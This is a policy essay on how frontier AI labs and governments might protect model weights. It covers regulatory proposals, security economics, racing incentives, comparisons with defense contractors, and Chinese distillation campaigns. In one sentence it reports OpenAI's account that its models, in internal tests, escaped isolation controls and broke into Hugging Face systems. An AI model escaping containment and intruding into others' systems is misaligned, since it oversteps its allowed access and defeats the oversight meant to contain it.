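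These duties are firmer than the ones Anthropic suggested in 2023, but they don't specify a security level or a class of attacker, and require only that the program be "scaled to the consequences of compromise." The proposed civil penalties are for skipping required evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report incidents, and Anthropic would also ban false statements. The listed offenses don't include having weak security, if the company describes it honestly. The framework also sets up channels for labs to report distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of another, which is both a security concern and a commercial threat to Anthropic.

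In September, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued similarly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. He said that voluntary commitments are a start, but that real security needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

OpenAI followed on October 21 with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which said governments should require developers, services that host models, businesses that build products on models, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI said this was partly because its own models, during internal tests, had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The requirement would cover the cloud companies that hold the labs' weights, as well as services that run freely available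 models in competition with OpenAI's.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, proposes placing resident examiners inside the labs. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in *Just Security* on November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the U.S. government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

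### Those who doubt that secrecy will work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case against treating AI like a weapon in their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology." They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because people and institutions are slow to change how they work. They oppose "nonproliferation," their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses to build it or bans on publishing weights. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to contain it. Such policies would also make society depend on a few companies' models, and one flaw could then do damage everywhere. They would rather focus on resilience, for example by fixing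 vulnerable software, so that an attacker with good AI could do less harm.

A lab could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and still spend heavily on security. But if they are right, a theft of model weights would do less harm than Aschenbrenner fears, and the government should sacrifice less to prevent one.

OpenAI agrees with part of this. It wrote in its April plan that AI with advanced hacking skills will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and that democracies should use their temporary lead to build lasting defenses. Security can lengthen that lead but not make it permanent. If a rival would match a model within eight months on its own, protecting the model's weights perfectly would delay the rival by at most eight months. Aschenbrenner thinks such a delay could be decisive, because AI that automates its own research might improve enormously in that time, and a country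 with a lead of only a month or two would have to skip safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him less about whether secrets leak than about how much can happen before they do. They think eight months matters much less, because most of the economy would barely have begun to use the model by then.

Defenders of open weights disagree more directly with the security proposals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies are skilled and most technology companies are easy to steal from. He said the likely result would be that a few large companies and America's adversaries had the best models, while startups and universities went without. The same month, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the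 risks.

Zuckerberg assumes that the labs' security will stay weak, which the security proposals are meant to change. His argument also suited Meta, which earned its money from advertising and could give models away at less cost than companies that sold access to them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Open release still conflicts with Arnold's plan, because a developer can't publish weights that the state keeps secret. The plan could therefore end open release for every model above the lowest tier.

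Another group suspects the companies' motives. In 2023 Andreessen warned that large AI companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from startups and open-source rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means bending the rules to its own advantage. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so it has a financial stake too. The charge is weaker against Anthropic's proposals, because its thresholds would exempt nearly every startup and its 2023 controls were cheap. Requiring isolated data centers and staff with security clearances would put smaller companies at more of a disadvantage, because much of the cost is the same however large the company is. A lab that had just grown past the threshold would have to spend a far larger share of its budget on them than OpenAI would.

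Arnold describes the case for a light touch but rejects it. Its supporters argue that labs already have strong reasons to keep their technology from China, so the government does not need to run their security as well if it limits chip exports and lets American companies innovate faster. The argument is weakest in assuming that those reasons are strong enough to make a company pay for defenses against a state.

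### From no state role to state-run sites

The proposals can be ranked by how much the government would do. Several fit at more than one level because they would treat some companies or models more strictly than others.

| Government's role | What changes for a lab | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No special role | Each lab decides how much security is worth paying for | Supporters of a light touch |
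| Voluntary help | It can accept or refuse threat intelligence, advice and help with vetting | Anthropic in 2023, as a first stage; Buchanan and Collins, for labs in general; OpenAI in April 2026 |
| Conditions on government business | It must meet security standards if it wants certain contracts | Anthropic in 2023, as a possible next stage; Buchanan and Collins, for national security work |
| Legal duties | It must run a security program whether or not it sells to the government | Gladstone in 2024, through licensing; Anthropic in June 2026; Nguyen; OpenAI in October 2026; *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |
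| Military-grade rules | Its staff need clearances and its best models become state secrets | Arnold, for high-risk models |
| State-owned or state-run sites | Its most sensitive work moves into facilities that the government owns or largely controls | Nevo, as an option to prepare; Aschenbrenner, for AGI |

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for the labs belong near the top of the table, although they want the government to do a good deal in other areas. Feldman and colleagues reject the first step because they don't want security to be a private business decision. Hendrycks and colleagues fit the table least well because their strategy centers on state action directed at other countries' AI projects.

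Anthropic took three years to move from proposing voluntary help to proposing legal duties. OpenAI's published proposals made the same shift in six months, although its April plan was mostly a list of its own commitments and did not argue against regulation. Models became far more capable in that time and both companies had incidents of their own, which is enough to explain the change without a hidden motive. Still, stopping at legal duties suits both companies, because a lab would still own its models, hire whom it likes and choose its customers. It could lose some of that freedom under either of the last two steps, which are also the ones designed with state attackers in mind.

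## Whether companies will pay for enough security on their own

People who would leave security to AI companies assume that the companies will buy enough of it. In economics, a company spends enough on security when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone. A company that counts only its own losses will usually stop spending before that point.

Mitch and colleagues give reasons why AI companies might or might not pay for enough security on their own. The companies own something valuable, care about their reputations, and have plenty of money and skilled engineers. Several have publicly promised to tighten security as their models improve. But they also compete hard, and security costs money and slows work down.

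### Losses that land on other people

If the owner of a chemical plant skimps on guards and an attacker blows up the tanks, the neighbors may lose much more than the owner does. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, which is one reason the federal government used to set security standards for such sites.

A stolen AI model could produce a large externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one making the decision. The lab might lose some sales and reputation, but if the thief used the model to break into hospitals, patients who may have no connection with the lab would suffer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Shareholders can lose only what they paid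 for their shares, so others would bear nearly all of a loss on that scale.

How much should a company spend if it counts only its own losses? Economists often start from the model that Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out. It describes a piece of information by three numbers: *t*, the chance that someone attacks it; *v*, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more; and *λ*, the company's loss if it does. The expected loss without new spending is *t* × *v* × *λ*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the company's net gain is:

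[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *tλ* − *z*

The company should keep spending until the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. That point depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *v*^(*αz* + 1), in which *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is at most 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 percent.

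The second family shows where the ceiling comes from. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the risk shrinks as *e*^(−*az*), where *a* measures how effective a dollar is. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is then ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* is *a* times the expected loss. This share is small when a dollar achieves very little, because security is then a poor buy, and also when a dollar achieves a great deal, because a little spending is then enough. The share peaks at *y* = *e*, where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. For the simplest functions in the first family, with *β* = 1, the ceiling is only 25 percent.

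Suppose, for illustration, that a lab faces a 20 percent chance each year that someone steals its best model, and that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Suppose also that security spending is just productive enough to put the lab at its 37 percent ceiling.

| | Counting only the lab's losses | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
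| Expected yearly loss with no new spending | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Ceiling on yearly spending (37 percent) | $0.74 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Best yearly spending | $0.74 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Yearly chance of theft that remains | 7.4 percent | 0.7 percent |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but the best amount for society is only about three times the best amount for the lab, because each additional dollar prevents less harm. The underspending still matters a great deal. An extra $1.7 billion a year would prevent about $6.6 billion of expected harm, but the lab would get only a tenth of that benefit.

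In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added externalities to the model in a paper that also appears in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). They found that harm to outsiders raises the best level of spending by at most 37 percent of that expected harm. In the example, that is 37 percent of $18 billion, or $6.6 billion. Adding the lab's own $0.74 billion gives the $7.4 billion ceiling.

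### Where the 37 percent rule breaks down

Gordon and Loeb built their model for ordinary business losses. They wrote that it was not meant for national assets or catastrophes, and a frontier AI model could involve both. They also assumed that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it minds a sure loss of $2 billion as much as a one-in-five chance of losing $10 billion. A company that fears ruin or a country that fears war would pay more than the formula suggests.

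The ceiling also depends on the shape of the function. Mathematicians have since extended the ceiling to a wider class of functions, but other researchers have shown that if one of the model's conditions is relaxed, the best level of spending can be as high as the whole expected loss.

For defenses against states, the most important assumption is probably that a company can buy security a little at a time. That assumption fails for an isolated data center, since half of one protects nothing. A project might cost $9 billion a year and cut the chance of theft from 20 percent to 2 percent. The lab in the example would refuse it, because its own expected losses would fall by only $1.8 billion. Society's expected losses would fall by $18 billion, so society should want the project, but the 37 percent rule would wrongly reject it because it costs 45 percent of society's expected loss. Gordon and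 Loeb acknowledge that a company will invest nothing if the fixed cost is large enough.

In their second family of functions, it can be best to spend nothing on information that is almost certain to leak, because each dollar reduces the risk so little. In one of their numerical examples, a company should protect information only if an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. A lab that expects a top intelligence service to get in regardless has the same reason to spend its money on stopping criminals instead. Anthropic's published security goals fit this pattern, although the company's stated reason is that no lab can stop such attackers yet.

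### Racing against a rival

Labs can spare money more easily than time. Mitch and colleagues argue that labs may think security slows development, and may be even less willing to invest in it if they think their rivals aren't.

A small game with made-up numbers shows the problem. Two labs each earn $10 billion a year if they move at the same pace. Strong security costs a lab $2 billion and slows it down, so if only one lab adopts it, the other takes $5 billion of its profit. A lab without strong security expects to lose $4 billion a year to theft. Each cell gives the first lab's profit and then the second's, in billions of dollars.

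| | Second lab secures its models | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab secures its models | 8, 8 | 3, 11 |
| First lab races | 11, 3 | 6, 6 |

Each lab earns $3 billion more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn $6 billion each, though they would earn $8 billion each if neither did. A rule that stopped both from racing would make both richer, even before counting the harm to outsiders.

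The trap depends on how much a lab expects to lose to theft. Above $7 billion a year, the lab would secure its models no matter what its rival did. Below $2 billion, both labs would be better off without strong security, and only outsiders would gain from a rule requiring it.

The evidence that real labs are in this trap is suggestive but thin. Mitch and colleagues cite former lab employees who described a lax approach to safety and security, but they interviewed relatively few current employees. Anthropic told investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as showing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other labs don't, but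 will take its other proposed steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. A lab in the table would behave the same way, though those steps concern the pace of development and not the protection of weights.

Rivals affect each other's security in another way. A thief needs only one good model, so a lab's spending does less good if a comparable model is unprotected at another lab. Mitch and colleagues found the same problem in the electric grid, where one careless utility can endanger the rest. But a lab might instead spend more on its own security than society would want if its defenses merely send the thief to a competitor, since the lab gains and society does not. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to include attacks that move elsewhere in this way. Overspending seems a smaller worry while all the labs are some way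 from stopping state attackers, but the possibility of displaced attacks does make the labs' total spending a poor measure of how safe the technology is.

### Security that nobody can see

Customers can test whether a model writes good code, but they can't test whether a spy could copy its weights, and most have little reason to care. A bank that rents a model wants the lab to protect the bank's data and may demand an audit of that protection. If China stole the weights, the bank's service would continue as before. Pressure from customers can therefore improve a lab's security without making the weights harder to steal, which is what worries governments.

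Investors have a reason to care about security, but they can't inspect companies' defenses and have no common standard for comparing them. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mixture of standards in their security frameworks, and that the companies tended to set different thresholds for when a model needs more protection. But investors can see when a product ships late. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe.

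A lab may not know that its security has failed. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, argued in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that victims never detect most state intrusions. He said that leaked National Security Agency records list many targets, and that most of those break-ins never became public. This is evidence about what the public learns rather than what victims know, but a lab has less incentive to pay for security if either is unaware of thefts. If only one theft in five becomes public, a lab concerned about its reputation has to worry about only a fifth of the damage. It also has a reason not to look too hard for thefts, since it loses no customers over one that nobody discovers.

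### Defenses that no single lab can build

Ladish cited an estimate that the research needed to stop the most capable states could take as long as five years. If one lab paid for it, much of the benefit would go to competitors, who could copy the designs or buy the finished product. If a program cost $3 billion and was worth $1 billion to each of five labs, it would be worth doing, but no lab would fund it alone.

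The labs could pool their money for research, but they couldn't buy what intelligence agencies know. A private company can't lawfully break into a foreign spy service to learn its plans, and it can't arrest or expel a spy.

Even governments that badly want security sometimes fail to achieve it. In the same talk, Ladish described how China stole designs for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion, by getting into the project's less secure companies and working outward. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the federal personnel office, including some from background investigations for security clearances. The US government had strong incentives to protect both, so these thefts suggest that security also depends on skill and the complexity of the systems, and that bigger penalties alone would not fix the labs' security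 problems.

### How much a lab has to lose

The market-failure argument is weakest in its estimate of the lab's own loss. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic's valuation was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, so the $10 billion loss in the worked example is about 1 percent of the company's value. Its models and methods are most of what it owns. If a theft wiped out 10 percent of its value, the private loss would be $100 billion. With the example otherwise unchanged, the lab would choose to spend $2.4 billion a year on security, compared with the social optimum of $2.9 billion, and the market failure would almost disappear.

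If the lab's private loss were $1 billion instead, it would spend nothing extra on security, although the best amount for society would still be about $2.4 billion.

How much a lab loses when its model is stolen depends mostly on who steals it. A competitor that sells a copy takes customers from the lab, but an intelligence service that runs the model in secret does not. Labs therefore have a strong commercial reason to prevent theft by rivals and a much weaker one to prevent the spying that governments fear most.

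Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing lists both kinds of loss. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company calls its weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. It warns that copying could make its products less distinctive and let competitors offer similar ones for less. It also warns that if it failed to keep foreign states from its technology, or merely seemed to fail, it could face regulatory action and lose business. That last risk is a private cost of state theft, and it could be large. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company cut off every customer's access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. But the company would bear this cost only if the government found out about the theft.

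Labs may also care about more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its public mission. Its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the general voting power after the listing, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. Dissatisfied shareholders would find it hard to force such a company to cut its security budget. But this structure doesn't require the directors to buy any particular level of security, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

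Ladish, by then a former Anthropic employee, guessed that commercial incentives might get labs to SL3 on RAND's scale, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. This was one person's judgment, but it has held up well so far, since the latest reported ratings put two of the leading labs around SL3.

### What the labs spend

No leading lab seems to publish its security budget, so the best evidence is indirect. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team had two part-time people when he worked there in 2022. Two years later it had a few dozen, and the company planned to double it soon. No law required this hiring, so Anthropic was willing to pay for at least some security on its own. But the growth doesn't show whether Anthropic hired enough people, because the company and the value of its models were also growing quickly.

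The labs could afford much more. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in its accounts and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Ten years of spending at the $7.4 billion ceiling would come to less than a tenth of those commitments. Anthropic is probably shorter of time and its best engineers' attention than of money. It told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

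### Liability, insurance and other pressures

The standard remedy for an externality is to make the company that causes it pay for the harm. If victims could sue a lab whose carelessness let someone steal its model, the lab would have to consider their losses as well as its own. It could also choose its own defenses, which it should understand better than a regulator does. Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to estimate how much breaches harm outsiders and how much of that harm the law already makes companies pay for.

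Someone harmed by a stolen model would find it difficult to win a lawsuit against the lab. They would have to show that the attacker used that particular model, that the lab had been careless, and that the lab should be liable for someone else's crimes. A lab that has told investors that spies want its weights might find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the theft. But much of the harm, such as a rival military's gain in strength, has no obvious plaintiff.

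If only one theft in five came to light, a court would have to award $450 billion for a theft that did $90 billion of harm, so that the lab's expected liability matched the harm. No lab could be sure of paying that much, and the threat of damages beyond what it owns would give it no further reason to prevent theft. Heavy liability could even make a lab more reluctant to report a theft.

An insurer would have its own reason to demand better security, as fire insurers demand sprinklers. But to set a sensible premium, it needs to know roughly how often thefts happen and how much damage they do, and nobody knows either for frontier models. Anthropic told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. The warning was about AI accidents and misuse in general, but it applies at least as well to theft by a state.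 Many cyber policies also exclude some state-backed attacks. And if a lab isn't liable for outsiders' losses, its insurer has no reason to cover them, and the premium won't reflect them.

Companies listed on the stock market have some added reason to prevent thefts, because they may have to disclose them. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules requiring listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. But a theft that harmed only outsiders might not qualify, and at a company as large as Google, even a theft that hurt the AI business might be too small to be material.

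The government is the one big customer that would suffer directly if a foreign state stole a model's weights, so it has good reason to ask how well they are protected before it buys. But it hasn't yet spent enough to have much influence as a customer. The Pentagon contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $200 million per lab, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion. Anthropic also has less to gain from such sales than its rivals, because the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over the safeguards on its models.

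### Remedies short of a mandate

Even if labs spend too little on security, that alone doesn't justify the government dictating what they do. If the technology they need doesn't exist yet, publicly funded research would help every lab without compelling any of them. If buyers and investors can't judge security, independent audits with published grades might be enough. A subsidy can cover the share of spending on a data center that benefits outsiders, although some of the money would pay for work the lab would have done anyway.

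Racing is harder to fix with a subsidy. In the two-lab game, the government would have to pay each lab slightly more than $3 billion a year before either would choose strong security, even though the security costs only $2 billion. Most of the payment would compensate each lab for the risk of falling behind its rival, but once both had accepted, they would move at the same pace. A rule requiring strong security at both labs would get the same result without a payment, but it would apply only to labs the government can regulate. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict American rules could help Chinese competitors. That objection is weaker if the Chinese competitor is also the likely thief, because weak security would then let it catch up by stealing from the American lab.

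The common rule could come from the industry itself rather than a government. When fraud spread and hurt its business, the payment card industry set security standards for everyone who handled card data. But some of the scanning tools this system relied on missed known flaws, so insecure firms received certificates. An agreement among AI labs could similarly reduce the losses they inflict on one another by racing. It would do less to prevent harm to outsiders, because the labs could agree on a level of security that suited them but was too low for everyone else.

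After a 1965 blackout left more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada without power, electric utilities formed a council to set voluntary reliability standards, which some utilities did not fully follow. The council could not punish them and asked Congress for help. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

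## Where AI companies differ from defense contractors

If Congress made security standards binding on AI labs, as it did for electric utilities, the closest template would be the rules for defense contractors. The government wrote those rules for companies that use its money and information to build things for it. AI labs differ from those companies in at least seven ways.

| Feature | Defense contractor | AI lab | Effect on the proposal |
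|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyer | One government | More than a billion people, and many businesses | Almost none |
| Source of the secrets | Mostly the government | The lab's own research | Needs a different legal basis |
| Right to refuse | It can turn down the contract | It would have to stop building frontier models | Needs a duty that doesn't depend on a contract |
| Who pays for security | Largely the government, through contract prices | The lab and its customers | Needs a decision on public funding |
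| Life of a secret | Often decades | Months to a few years | Needs approval of sites, not of each model |
| Internet connection | Secret work can stay offline | Sales depend on it | Defeats full isolation of models on sale |
| Copying through ordinary use | The government can approve each foreign buyer | Anyone with an account can try | Needs separate rules on customers |

### Buyers, secrets and the right to refuse

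Companies that sell to the public can still be held to strict security standards. Nuclear power plants sell electricity to households, and federal rules require them to keep armed guards and withstand mock attacks. But when the government isn't a company's main customer, it lacks the leverage a main customer has.

A more important difference is where the secrets come from. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out that earlier strategic technologies were developed largely under the Defense Department, whereas private firms have driven frontier AI. The executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that is owned by, controlled by or produced for the government, and a lab's commercial weights don't obviously qualify.

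Congress has passed laws that impose secrecy on private inventions before. The government interprets the Atomic Energy Act to mean that nuclear weapons designs are secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. Private ownership therefore doesn't prevent the government from imposing secrecy rules, but applying them to AI labs would require a new law or a broad reading of an existing one.

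Such a law should not cover everything about a model. The military can keep a weapon's performance secret, but the public uses AI models and has an interest in knowing what they can do. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) listed information that labs should share with the public, the government or auditors, such as results of risk tests and data on how far AI is automating AI research. Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research center and once sat on OpenAI's board, found little overlap between that list and the trade secrets worth guarding.

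A contractor that finds the security rules too expensive can avoid them by no longer bidding for contracts. If AI labs could opt out the same way, the rules might not cover the lab that most needed them. They also wouldn't cover any lab the Pentagon refused to buy from, as it has refused to buy from Anthropic. The rules would have to apply because of something a frontier lab can't avoid, such as training with more than a set amount of computing power.

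Defense contractors can stop supplying the Pentagon if they find its security rules too burdensome. The Pentagon suspended its independent cybersecurity inspections partly because they threatened to drive suppliers away. AI labs couldn't leave in the same way under a security law, so officials would get less warning that a rule was unreasonable. The law would need to include another way for labs to complain and for officials to revise the rules.

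### Who pays for the guards

Defense contractors recover much of their security spending through the prices they charge. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. A cost is allowable if it is reasonable, can fairly be assigned to the contract, follows the accounting rules and the contract's terms, and isn't on a list of excluded items such as alcohol and most lobbying. Federal purchasing rules have long allowed contractors to charge for guards and for complying with military security requirements.

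A guarded building usually serves several contracts, so the contractor adds its cost to overhead and divides it among its customers. A company that spends $100 million on security and does 90 percent of its work on government contracts that reimburse costs can recover about $90 million. On a fixed-price contract, it has to estimate the cost in advance and include it in its bid, but its competitors face the same rules and have to do this too. The government also pays directly for background investigations of contractors' employees.

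Under the same formula, a lab would recover almost nothing. At its latest reported pace, Anthropic brings in about $67 billion a year, and the Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million per lab. Even if a lab of that size received the full amount in one year, the government would account for 0.3 percent of its business and would cover $3 million of a $1 billion security program. The lab might not receive any separate payment for security, because buyers of standard commercial products pay a market price and don't reimburse the seller's costs.

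Applying the contractor rules to AI companies would impose the same security requirements without the government funding that contractors receive. The proposal could still work, since banks and power plants pay for their own protection and pass the cost on to customers. Arnold, who wants the government to share the cost, expects federal partnerships to strengthen the leading labs financially, which smaller competitors might consider a drawback. Reimbursement also gives companies less reason to look for cheaper security.

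### Secrets that age quickly, on machines that stay online

A fighter design can remain in use for decades. A classified document stays classified for 10 years by default if officials can't name an earlier release date, and they can set the period at up to 25 years. AI models go out of date much sooner. The Chinese lab Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Each training run also produces many intermediate versions.

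If inspectors had to approve each model separately, a model might be replaced before it was approved. They could instead approve the data center, the network and the procedures, and that approval could cover any model trained there. Restrictions on the weights could also lapse once comparable models were widely available. Securing the weights is easier because they need protection for perhaps a year or two rather than a generation, although training methods can stay useful for longer.

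The internet connection is a bigger problem. A contractor can design a missile on a network with no connection outside the building, but a lab has to load its weights onto machines that answer requests from all over the world. Aschenbrenner's proposal to cut off even the data centers that serve customers from the internet would end the business of selling access to models, unless it allowed a narrow channel for prompts and answers.

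Such a channel could still protect the weights, because customers need only the text. Suppose a server handles 1,000 users at once and sends each of them 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token. Its total output is 200 kilobytes a second, so a thief who took it over would need 58 days to send out one terabyte of weights. But a thief who controlled a thousand such servers could send out the terabyte in 83 minutes, or in about six days by hiding it in 1 percent of the traffic. Limits on outgoing data therefore have to apply to each server, and a thief who breaks into one server must not be able to get into the others through it.

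### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the hardest case because the copying happens through the service that the lab sells. The technique itself is ordinary. Toner notes that Google distills its large Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Flash versions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways in which a rival can use someone else's model (CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers Chinese companies in particular):

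- to write new training examples
- to spell out its reasoning step by step, so that the new model can imitate it
- to remove errors and junk from data the rival already has
- to grade the new model's attempts at hard problems, which steers its training by trial and error

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed figures from a lab. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese firms: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model.

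On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory. They said six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness."

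According to the agencies, the firms spread their requests across the labs' own services, cloud companies and resellers that hide who the customer is. They get around bans on Chinese users through gray-market proxies called "transfer stations," and save money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. If a lab blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also test the answers for signs that a lab has deliberately degraded them.

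China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The general charge has more support, since OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

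### How much distillation gives away

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. Toner told the Senate that it is probably not the only or even the main reason they keep up, and that it cannot be used to steal a whole model. A White House memo from April 2026, quoted by Asia Times, also conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a lab catch up with the rival, not overtake it. CNAS considers the threat serious but says that measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

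The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. If so, distillation was valuable to Z.AI, and American labs can limit it. But the same month, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones because of a new design, which suggests that the company also has ideas of its own.

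Changing a model's answers may do little to stop others from copying it. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a small model on 10,000 answers from a larger one, first unaltered and then altered in nine ways. Paraphrasing the answers had almost no effect. Replacing 30 percent of them with wrong ones made the copy slightly worse at conversation but no worse at coding. Only removing the written reasoning had a large effect, cutting the copy's score on competition math problems from 68 to 31 percent, but it did not hurt the copy's coding. The agencies' three main recommendations are to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence between companies, and alter the answers given to suspected copiers. Jiang's results cast doubt on the third, though they may not carry over to frontier models, because both models tested were small and related to each other.

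Labs may be unable to see copying that happens through Amazon's cloud, because Amazon promises customers that it won't show their prompts and answers to the company that made the model. Blocking also hurts honest customers. Toner warned that many countermeasures would flag legitimate use, and Anthropic has told developers that one of its changes may require them to adjust software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Courts may not help much either. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks distillation as the labs describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim under current law, though using false identities might support other claims.

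Clearances and guarded rooms would stop none of this. Arms export rules are a closer parallel because officials decide which foreign buyers may have a weapon, but nobody can examine a billion users that closely. Labs, cloud companies and resellers would all need rules for checking the identity of heavy users.

Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, copies only part of the original's ability and requires chips, engineers and months of work, so guarding the weights is still worthwhile. But the better distillation works, the less a government gains by protecting the weights of a model that anyone can query, so contractor-grade security makes the most sense for models that are not yet on sale.

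### Commercial and secret work in one company

People who favor securing AI companies like defense contractors can point to companies that already serve both the government and the public. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for the US government, some of them for classified data, and serve other customers from ordinary ones. SpaceX launches spy satellites and sells home internet service to millions of people.

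The cloud example applies only partly to AI labs. Government cloud regions mainly protect the government's data, which stays inside them, while much of the software also runs in commercial regions. A lab has to protect the software itself, including the model weights. CSIS reports that Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Even if Los Alamos guards its copy well, a thief can try to steal the same weights from a commercial data center.

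SpaceX is a better precedent. American export rules treat rocket technology much like a weapon, so the company has to protect its designs even when it launches a commercial satellite. Its customers buy a launch without receiving the blueprints, much as an AI company's customers buy answers without receiving the model's weights. But AI customers can use those answers to help train another model, while a satellite owner can't learn to build a rocket by buying launches.

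Combining the two kinds of work is also risky. CSIS warns that a hacker who only wanted commercial AI secrets might break into a system close to nuclear research. Officials could wrongly conclude that the hacker was preparing for an attack and respond far more forcefully.

### Fencing off the newest models

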